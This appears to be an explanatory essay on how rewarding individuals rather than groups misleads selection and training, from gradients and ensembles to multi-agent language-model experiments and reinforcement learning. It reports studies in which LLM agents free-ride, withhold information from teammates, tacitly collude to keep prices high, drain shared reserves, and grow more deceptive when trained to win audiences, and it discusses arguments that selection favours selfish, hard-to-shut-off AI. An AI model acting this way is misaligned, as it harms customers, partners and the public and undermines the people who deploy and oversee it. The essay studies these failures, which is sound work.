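The individual score also partly rewarded teamwork. Once any predator caught a prey, the distance to that prey counted as zero for all three, so a blocker got credit for helping the others. Each predator also came from a separate population, so a blocker competed only with other candidates for its position and could not lose its place to a more aggressive teammate. The study is therefore a good warning against careless group scores, but it provides little evidence about whether purely individual scores are safe.

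*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) simulates selection among both agents and colonies. Each colony has up to 50 agents. An agent can graze by moving more slowly than the average agent, or draw resources from a richer neighbour on contact. Agents with lasting reserves reproduce, and those that stay poor die. For 2,000 generations, a separate algorithm selects the features that all members of a colony share, scoring each colony mainly on its total net intake.

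The selected colonies kept using both sources of food. When the researchers gave a colony random shared features instead, its net intake stayed near zero, even though births and deaths still selected among its members. A fair comparison of the two levels would give individual selection as much time and computing power as group selection, but the random colony had only one run of 10,000 time steps in which to improve.

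### The missing term in the gradient

Most large models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of parameters instead of choosing among candidates, but the same reasoning applies. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In the simplest case, the change equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness, which is how much fitness rises per unit of the trait. In gradient descent, the change in a parameter equals a step size multiplied by the slope of performance. In both cases, the direction of change depends on whose performance the slope measures.

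Suppose that a system has n parts. Part i has a parameter x(i) and a score S(i), which may depend on the parameters of all the parts. The group outcome G is the sum of the scores. Writing ∂G/∂x(i) for the slope of G when only x(i) changes, we get

∂G/∂x(i) = ∂S(i)/∂x(i) + the sum of ∂S(j)/∂x(i) over the n − 1 other parts

The first term, a(i), is the part's direct effect, and the remaining sum, b(i), adds up its indirect effects. If we train each part on its own score, x(i) changes by the step size times a(i), and b(i) plays no role. If we train every part on G, x(i) changes by the step size times a(i) + b(i). For small steps, the group outcome changes by

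- step size × the sum of [a(i)² + a(i) × b(i)] with separate scores;
- step size × the sum of [a(i) + b(i)]² with the group outcome as the score.

The second expression is never negative, but the first is negative if the harm the parts do to one another outweighs their effects on themselves. The first expression closely resembles the one for individual selection among unrelated animals, with squares in place of the variance of direct effects and products in place of the covariance.

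In the ten-bed garden, a is 5 and b is −9 for every bed. Suppose all the valves are half open and the step size is 0.01. One step of training on separate scores opens each valve by 0.05, and the garden loses 2 kg. One step of training on the total closes each valve by 0.04, and the garden gains 1.6 kg.

Neural network training normally uses *backpropagation* to calculate the slopes. Backpropagation starts with a single loss at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, adding up every route by which each parameter affects that loss. If a change to one neuron would help some later neurons and disturb others, the slope includes both effects. The neurons have no scores of their own, so none can score better by making the rest of the network worse. This is the main reason not to expect an equivalent of pecking inside an ordinary network.

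Backpropagation still has a weakness when many parameters move at once, because it calculates each slope as if the other parameters stayed fixed. Suppose ten parameters, all starting at zero, should add up to 1, and the loss is the squared error. Raising any one of them by 1 would reduce the loss from 1 to 0, but raising all ten by 1 would increase it to 81, because the sum would be 10.

This is a group-level side effect even though the loss measures exactly what we want. Raising each parameter by only 0.1 avoids it. Engineers therefore use small steps, or scale each step according to how quickly the slopes change. Frank treats this scaling, like the slope, as a basic part of learning algorithms. An engineer who watches the global loss will see the problem immediately, unlike the grower who weighs each bed separately.

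### Separate scores inside one model

Some methods do give the parts of a network their own scores. Backpropagation stores every layer's intermediate results until the backward calculation reaches them. To save memory or train several layers at once, an engineer can attach a small classifier to each block of layers. Each block learns to reduce its own classifier's error, called a *local loss*. It passes its output to the next block but receives no slopes from later blocks.

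The block may lower its local loss by discarding information that only later layers could have used, even when the loss accurately measures how well the small classifier predicts the answer from the block's output. Suppose an input contains three yes-or-no signals, and the first block can pass on only two. Signal A matches the correct answer 75 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the other signals. Signals B and C reveal nothing about the answer on their own, but the correct answer is yes exactly when they differ.

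If the attached classifier can only add up evidence from separate signals, it does best with A. The block therefore keeps A and must drop B or C. The later layers could have compared B with C, but without both signals they cannot do better than 75 per cent. With one global loss, the first block could learn to pass on B and C, and the network could answer correctly every time. A more powerful local classifier would solve this example, but only by doing some of the computation meant for the later layers.

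*Mixture-of-experts* models are a less clear case. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. The experts usually learn from the global loss, so strictly they do not have separate scores. But each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that happens to be slightly better at the start gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets even more. Most of the experts then learn very little, even though each routing choice may be right for its token.

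Tokens can also crowd one another out if each expert can process only a fixed number of them. Suppose eight tokens would each have a loss of 1.0 with expert A and 1.1 with expert B. Each expert can process four tokens, and any token over that limit has a loss of 3. The total loss is 16 if all eight go to A, and 8.4 if four go to each expert.

A common remedy is a penalty for uneven use of the experts, calculated over a large batch of tokens. This penalty scores the experts as a group. If it is too strong, the model sends tokens to unsuitable experts to keep their use even.

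### Ensembles and false disagreement

An *ensemble* is a set of models whose predictions are averaged. Engineers usually train each member on its own loss and combine the members afterwards. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, explain what this leaves out. When the loss is the squared error,

ensemble's error = average error of the members − diversity

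where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean. They show that a similar equation holds for a wide range of other losses.

Suppose that an ensemble averages its members' predictions and the right answer is 10. If two members both predict 9, each has a squared error of 1, and so does the ensemble. If one predicts 8 and the other 12, each has a squared error of 4, but the ensemble's error is zero. The members' own losses favour the first pair, although the second makes the better ensemble. Neither member makes the other's score worse, but their individual losses don't account for the diversity that improves the ensemble.

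Jeffares and colleagues found that training all the members together on the ensemble's error, the obvious remedy, gave worse results than training them separately. They compared the two methods on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using eight kinds of network. Separate training was more accurate every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. For instance, an ensemble of five small ResNet-18 networks labelled 68.1 per cent of new images correctly after separate training and 62.7 per cent after joint training.

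The joint loss constrains the individual members very little. In the example above, the two members could also predict −90 and 110, because the average would still be 10 and the joint loss zero. Separate losses would pull both members back towards 10. Jeffares and colleagues use the term "learner collusion" for members that shift their predictions in opposite directions, which makes them appear diverse without adding useful information. The term is a metaphor, since the effect requires no communication or planning.

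To look for it, the researchers trained ensembles on four sets of numerical data with a blended loss:

(1 − β) × average error of the members + β × ensemble's error

The ensemble's members are trained separately when β is 0 and fully jointly when β is 1. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own error. About half of this diversity disappeared when the researchers subtracted a constant from each member's predictions to remove its tendency to predict too high or too low. Dropping some members at random also did much more damage when β was close to 1, as expected if the members had been cancelling out one another's errors.

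These tests are good evidence that the disagreement was partly false, but they do not fully explain the poor results on new data. Constant shifts that cancel on the training examples also cancel on every new example, so removing them leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. The harm must come from something else, such as shifts that vary with the input and no longer cancel on new inputs. In tests on images, the gap between training loss and test loss grew under joint training. This is consistent with shifts that vary with the input, but also with the simpler explanation that joint training turns the ensemble into a single large model that overfits.

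The joint loss was the right score for the group on the training examples, but doing well on those examples became a poor guide to doing well on others, which is a more ordinary kind of Goodhart problem. Separate losses avoided some of this by requiring every member to be a good model on its own. That requirement makes more sense for an ensemble, in which each member can do the whole task, than for a layer, which prepares information for other layers.

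A mixture of the two scores may work better than either one alone. The collusion appeared mostly when β was close to 1, so Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partly joint training may be worth pursuing, although their first attempt to prevent collusion failed. Muir's team recommended a similar compromise for quail.

### Selection in a market for AI systems

Companies and users also select among finished AI systems when they decide which to buy, copy or switch off. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. He expects AI systems to meet the three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.

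A company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will generally do better. Similarly, a system that is closely integrated into a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to remain in use. Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and armies to adopt such systems even if some developers build safer ones.

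In this argument, each AI system is an individual and its score is how widely people adopt it. The harm it does to everyone else is an indirect effect that the adopter may not count. The three conditions alone are not enough to produce a bad result, since any flock of hens meets them. For a bad result, the features that win customers must also tend to harm other people, and breeders have found that the relation between direct and indirect effects can be positive or negative.

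Hendrycks supports this step mainly with hypothetical stories and the history of AI. He points out that Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas later systems were more capable but harder to understand. This is reasonable evidence that competition can erode a safety feature, but weaker evidence for selfishness, because a program can be hard to understand without harming anyone.

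Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is closer to domestication than to natural selection. People decide which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and helpful ones, just as farmers chose docile animals. Boudry adds that companies, customers and regulators press for such systems, and that developers retrain models that deceive people. On this view, AI systems would become dangerously selfish only if they went feral, reproducing without human control over many generations.

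In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. But they find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring, because selecting AI systems for intelligence might make them harder to control, whereas selecting cows for milk does not. Anyone can also copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and later users may select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters.

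Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. His answer about many users is better. Thousands of farmers with different tastes also bred dogs and crops, and their combined choices still counted as domestication. Boudry says that if some users breed addictive or malicious systems, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

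The quail were fully domesticated, yet deaths increased in the line that Muir selected on each bird's own growth. People who control reproduction can choose what to select for, but their score may still leave out the harm that one individual does to another. This harm can occur even if nobody has bad intentions.

Domestication therefore counters Hendrycks's argument only where the people choosing AI systems feel the effects of their choices or are held accountable for them. A company will soon replace a negotiating agent that cheats the company. But if the agent gets better prices by misleading suppliers, the company may buy more copies unless the suppliers find out or a regulator penalises the company.

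## Agents rewarded separately in a shared environment

The simplest way to train many agents for one purpose is to reward each agent for its own results. A crowded road illustrates the problem with this approach.

### A crowded road

Suppose x drivers use a road and each gets a benefit of 10 − x, because every extra car slows the others down. Staying at home is worth 0, so the total benefit is x(10 − x).

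Drivers who follow their own reward keep joining the road as long as they gain from it. The ninth driver gains 1, but a tenth would gain nothing, so nine drivers use the road. Their total benefit is 9, the same as one driver would gain alone. The highest possible total is 25, when five drivers use the road and gain 5 each.

The xth driver gains 10 − x and reduces the benefit to each of the other x − 1 drivers by 1, so the total benefit changes by 10 − x − (x − 1) = 11 − 2x. This change is the driver's *difference reward*, the total benefit with the driver on the road minus the total with the driver at home.

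| Drivers on the road | Each driver's own reward | Total benefit | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

Drivers who follow the difference reward stop joining the road once it has five cars. A road authority could get the same result by charging each driver x − 1, the total loss that the driver's car causes the others. With five cars on the road, each driver would pay 4 and keep 1.

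### Factored and learnable rewards

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) turned this into a general design problem, which is to choose private rewards that produce a good group outcome when each agent learns to increase its own reward. Wolpert and Tumer were working at NASA on systems such as satellite constellations and communication networks, which can be too large for a central controller. Governments face a similar problem, but they can only add rules and fines to what people already want, whereas an engineer can choose an agent's entire reward.

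A good private reward has to meet two requirements. One is that it must be *factored*, meaning that a change in the agent's action raises the reward exactly when it raises the group outcome, whatever the other agents do. A driver's own benefit is not factored, because the sixth driver gains 4 by joining while the total falls by 1.

A reward is *learnable* if it depends mainly on the agent's own action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, measure this with a ratio that is roughly

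learnability = change in the reward when the agent changes its action ÷ variation in the reward that comes from the other agents

If the ratio is low, the agent cannot tell whether a high reward came from its own choice or from somebody else's.

The two requirements conflict because the value of an action to the group usually depends on what the other agents do. Joining the road is good if four others are on it and bad if five are, so a factored reward has to vary with the traffic. A reward of 1 for joining and 0 for staying at home would be perfectly learnable, but it would teach agents to join even when the road is full.

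The most obvious factored reward is to give every agent the group outcome. Suppose that 100 agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and the group outcome is the sum. Switching one agent's choice changes the sum by 1, while the other 99 choices give it a standard deviation of about 5. To measure the effect of its choice with a standard error of 0.5, the agent would have to try each action about 200 times. In a group of 10,000, it would have to try each about 20,000 times.

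A difference reward can remove much of this noise. Its general form is

difference reward = G(everyone's actions) − D(the other agents' actions)

where G is the group outcome and D can be any function that leaves out the agent's own action. When the agent alone changes its action, D stays the same, so the reward changes by exactly as much as G. A difference reward is therefore always factored, and the choice of D affects only the noise. One convenient D is the group outcome with the agent's action replaced by a fixed one, such as staying at home. In the group of 100, the other agents' choices then appear in both terms and cancel out. On the road they cancel only partly, since 11 − 2x still depends on the traffic.

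Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on a problem with 100 imperfect measuring devices. Each agent decided whether to include one device in a set whose errors were meant to average nearly zero. Over 200 time steps, agents that were all rewarded with the group outcome struggled to learn. The most successful agents received a difference reward in which D was the average group outcome over the agent's own possible actions. Their advantage over a simple search grew with the size of the problem, up to a factor of twenty with 1,000 agents. Difference rewards based on a fixed action did not share this advantage, and their results improved with size only about as fast as those of random choices. A factored reward therefore does not guarantee that agents will learn well.

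To compute a difference reward, the engineer has to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which usually takes a simulator or a good model of the system. A factored reward also guides an agent correctly only when the other agents' actions stay fixed. If two robots must lift a table together, neither improves anything by lifting alone, so both may learn to leave it on the floor. Ten drivers who all see an empty road may all join it at once and crowd it, much as ten parameters can overshoot when they move together.

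### Free riding and reasoning models

Sharing a reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. If two agents receive the same reward and one does nearly all the work, the learning program reinforces what both did, including the second agent's idleness. The idle agent can still learn that working raises the reward, but if its partner is already doing well, the increase may be too small to learn from.

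Free riding is a more direct problem when agents pay for their own effort and split the proceeds. Economists study it with the public goods game, which Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted for language models. In each round an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool:

payoff = tokens kept + 1.6 × total contributions ÷ number of agents in the pool

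With seven agents in the pool, an agent that contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back about 0.23, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Keeping the token therefore leaves the agent 0.77 better off and the group 0.6 worse off. An equal share of the group's earnings is not a factored reward, because the agent gives up the whole token but gets only a seventh of the benefit.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. The agents could choose between a pool whose members could reward or punish one another and one without sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), contributed five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. Four models without this training never contributed so little. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, also never contributed so little at its medium setting, and two of the other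 reasoning versions were run only once each.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a one-round game for four players. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Contributions fell from 100 trials to 2 when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoned, but only from 99 to 93 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The differences between developers were also large, as DeepSeek-V3 contributed in just 23 trials even without reasoning.

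When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o think in 15 steps, it contributed in only a third of trials. This seems to be good evidence that reasoning caused the drop, because the model stayed the same, but some of the drop may come from the content of the steps. GPT-4o had written them, and one such list ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

Their repeated game is closer to the breeder's problem. Over ten rounds in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. A company that compared the two models' scores in a mixed group would choose o1, and would do much worse after switching every agent to it.

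Newer results suggest that reasoning no longer separates cooperative models from selfish ones. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games and told each to maximise its own points. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model nearly always chose the selfish action in a single round, and Gemini did so with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it mostly kept its money in the public goods game. These results are weak evidence of the models' own tendencies, because the selfish action is the correct way to follow the instruction in a single round of most of these games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so their results are better evidence.

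Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that cooperating could raise an agent's own score. In one version, the agents could propose and vote on contracts under which players paid one another depending on their actions. Like the road charge, these payments can make an agent's effect on others part of its own score. Contracts raised the average payoff from 7 to 80, on a scale where 0 means that everyone is selfish and 100 means that everyone cooperates. The average reached 70 when a mediator could act for the players, 59 when the game was repeated with the same partner, and only 23 to 32 when agents were given information about a new partner's past behaviour.

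The team also simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. In the unchanged games, this individual selection drove out the more cooperative models and lowered the average payoff from 7 to 2. The same selection raised the average to at least 99 when the games included contracts, mediators or repeated play. Selection was equally strict in both cases, so the difference came from what the score included.

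All of these agents received their goals in a prompt, without training on the payoffs, and a prompt may have less influence than a reward. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the whole group's revenue. The agents needed information from one another to complete tasks. Sending it cost nothing, but an agent's own payoff depended only on the tasks it completed itself.

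OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the possible total, the weaker o3-mini 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. Across eight models, general capability was almost unrelated to the result, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate relation. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, the score was 15 per cent. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information.

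The same conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered 95 per cent of requests in the normal game. Its result fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the program made the requests instead. The program's better requests should have improved the result, so their large number may have changed how the model behaved. In models that did withhold information, a small bonus for each truthful answer improved cooperation considerably.

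### Shared resources

When agents share a resource, what one agent takes today reduces what everyone can take later. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), Turner warned in 1993 that artificial agents could reproduce the tragedy of the commons. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were playing harvesting games by 2017. In 2024, the GovSim benchmark put groups of language models in charge of simulated fisheries and pastures, and most groups failed to preserve the resource.

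Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues asked when this failure begins. They had four copies of a model play households with solar power and told each to keep its own electricity running. The households could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when partly full. They could also store energy privately or use less. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The team tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3.

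All three models preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill per round. When demand was 20 per cent higher than that, all three drained it. Their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill, and the reserve had fallen below its most productive level by rounds five to seven. The same households had less electricity in later rounds as a result.

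These results do not fit well with the classic explanation that each user gains by taking more, whatever the others do. The team calculated that selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95 per cent of service now. The models behaved more like selfish users who cared much less about the future. They served both their own instruction and the group badly, so the experiment is better evidence of shortsightedness than of individual scores that are accurate but misleading about the group. Testing a single household with its own reserve would help to distinguish the two explanations.

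An agent's position can also affect how much it takes from a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents with equal power seldom took more than their fair share of a common pool, with over-use between 0 and 19.8 per cent across six models. When one agent was the boss of the others, its over-use reached 84.3 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 100 per cent for GPT-5.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when users copy one another's agents. They asked three models to write strategies for three games, either for a selfish user or for one who cared about the group, and to turn the strategies into code. They then simulated 512 users, who met in random groups and tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table gives the resulting welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst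 possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65 | 4 |
| Contributing enough to prevent a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a common resource | 91 | 15 |

The public goods game shows why group size matters. A contributor gives up 1 to produce 2, which the group divides equally. In a group of four, the contributor gets back 0.5 and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back 0.03 and loses 0.97. The group gains 1 in either case, but copying the users with the highest payoffs penalises contributors almost twice as much in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative users by chance, and those users then do well. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, but larger groups remained riskier.

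In one real case, programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. Each program was gathering data for its own operator, and the sites bore the combined load. A milder version could occur inside one company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid requests to an online service. It adds that an agent that respects a shared resource soon loses out to others that do not. Monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties can prevent this, as they have in many human communities.

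### Pricing agents

When the agents are competing sellers, the usual problem is reversed because cooperation among them harms customers. The sellers would earn more together if none of them cut prices, but each can take customers from its rivals by doing so. This free riding on the others' restraint benefits customers, whose losses when sellers cooperate are not counted in any seller's score.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs needed long and costly training, which made them unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language models can do the same without such training. They had two agents set prices repeatedly and told each to maximise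 its firm's long-term profit. The agents saw both prices and their own sales, but could not communicate and were not told that the rival was a computer.

Prices quickly settled above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated that long-term profit was important, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To test the cause, Fish and colleagues inserted passages about avoiding price wars into an agent's written reasoning, and the agent then charged substantially more. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

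In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far this depends on having two similar sellers. Most of their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| Two that maximise immediate profit | about 0% |
| One of each | 10% |
| Two long-run sellers, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
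| Two long-run sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three long-run sellers | 36% |
| Four long-run sellers | 11% |
| Five long-run sellers | 3% |

High prices were therefore far from inevitable, though adding a third seller raised them before further competition lowered them. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived several differences between the firms, whereas Keppo and colleagues found that unequal patience or data greatly reduced them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams varied different things. Patience can also be helpful or harmful, depending on the environment. More concern for the future would have preserved the energy reserve, but it sustains high prices among sellers, because patient sellers avoid price cuts that could provoke retaliation.

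Keppo and colleagues report that an explicit instruction to avoid collusion reduces it, but sellers have little reason to add one because doing so lowers their profits. Evidence from real markets is still thin, but a 2024 field study they cite found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors used it. Testing one firm's pricing program against rivals without one would not have revealed the problem.

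### Moloch's Bargain

The language model experiments described so far set the agents' goals with prompts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win customers, voters and readers, and measured whether the models became less honest. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote pitches for electronic products on Amazon for the sales task, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies for the election task, and posts about news articles for the social media task. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

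GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In training, a model wrote two messages about the same item, and each character gave its thoughts and picked one. In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience had picked. In the second, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts.

El and Zou measured success by making each trained model compete with its untrained version for the audience's choice. They report the win rate minus 50 per cent, so a gain of 6 means the trained model won 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of unwanted content. It checked for disinformation by looking for figures not in the source, and for populism by looking for phrases such as "take back".

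| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain in win rate (points) | – | 0.08 | 0.52 | – | 6.26 | 5.93 |
| Misrepresentation (% of messages) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** gain in win rate (points) | – | 2.41 | 3.04 | – | 4.16 | 4.87 |
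| Populism (%) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (%) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Social media:** gain in win rate (points) | – | 5.44 | 7.51 | – | 2.82 | 2.43 |
| Disinformation (%) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (%) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's summary presents the results more dramatically, with a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populism. On social media, it reports 7.5 per cent more engagement alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points of win rate against the untrained model, while the harms are relative increases, mostly from low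 starting points. For example, the 188.6 per cent increase is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of messages.

The summary also combines figures from different training runs. The sales gain comes from Llama trained on choices, while the rise in deception comes from Llama trained on choices and comments. The gain in votes comes from Llama, but the harms reported with it come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same run.

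The sales results give little evidence that the models traded honesty for customers. Llama won many more customers but misrepresented products only slightly more often, a rise smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any extra customers. The election results are more consistent, since both models gained votes and both kinds of unwanted content increased. On social media, Qwen invented more figures while Llama invented fewer.

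El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, win rates rose at least as much as before, and populism and misrepresentation again increased. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Real people also compared pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), which is close to the result with the simulated audience. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although 38 people made them, across 49 products. The participants chose between texts and did not buy anything.

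El and Zou's design does not separate the effect of competition from that of training to persuade, because the audience always compared two messages and the model always learned from the winner. They did not train a control model on ratings of one message at a time. If such a model had become equally dishonest, competition would not have been the cause. They also had no control trained on messages picked at random, which would have shown how much of the change comes from extra training of any kind.

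Their win rates suggest another way competition could still matter, though it was not tested. The total number of votes is fixed, so a candidate can gain votes only if a rival loses them. If both candidates used identically trained models, neither would have an advantage, and voters would read more populist rhetoric from both. If only one candidate went back to the untrained Llama, that candidate would lose four or five points.

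## Rewarding each answer separately and losing variety across answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same question. People often want more than one answer, as when a user asks for ten possible names for a bakery, or a programmer samples 100 versions of a program and keeps one that passes its tests. Each answer is then an individual, and the group outcome is how useful the whole set is. Reinforcement learning normally rewards each answer separately, which can leave a model producing many copies of one good answer.

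### How one answer can take all the probability

Suppose a model knows three names for a bakery, with rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, and starts by giving each of them a third of the time. If π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, then

expected reward = the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all answers

This expression is linear in the probabilities. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from the third name to the first adds 0.0002 to the expected reward, however much has already moved, so the expected reward is highest, at 0.90, when the model gives the first name every time. A user who wants ideas would probably prefer an equal mixture, but that has an expected reward of 0.89. If all three names had the same reward, every mixture would have the same expected reward, including one with a single name.

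The rewards here can be perfectly accurate, and no name lowers another's reward. As with the ensembles described earlier, how much an answer adds to the set depends on the other answers in it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of such a collapsed model still scores well, so no quality measure for single outputs reveals the problem.

Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents it as the obvious remedy for collapse, usually at the cost of some reward. The model then maximises

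expected reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over the model's answers, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y. KL is zero if the model has not changed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution, in which π(y) is proportional to

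π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

For the bakery names, the result depends heavily on β:

| β | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | about 0.005% | almost 0% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this solution is unique and leaves some probability on every answer that the starting model could give. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but this is true only in the narrow sense that none of those probabilities falls to zero. In the last row of the table, the second name appears about once in 22,000 answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which maximising expected reward pushes the model towards collapse, and the penalty only opposes that push and needs careful tuning.

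Answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the starting model, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also shows. The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's variety among equally rewarded answers but adds none. The same paper considers training in rounds, where each round starts from the model produced by the previous one. Ten rounds with β at 0.1 concentrate the answers as much as one round with β at 0.01, because each round multiplies an answer's relative probability by the same reward-dependent factor.

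Without a penalty, even equally good answers can drift apart. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use a simplified model of training in which one step changes the logarithm of an answer's probability by

step size × current probability × (reward − average reward)

apart from an adjustment that is the same for every answer. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8. With a step size of 1, the two correct answers gain 0.10 and 0.06, so the ratio between them rises from 1.67 to 1.73. The commoner answer pulls ahead because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

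### What pass@k measures

For questions with a right answer, researchers usually measure the value of a set by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a test with many problems, pass@k is the average over the problems. Two models that each face the same two problems show how pass@1 and pass@8 can disagree:

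| Success rates on the two problems | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An engineer who compares single answers will choose the second model, even though a user who can check eight answers would do much better with the first.

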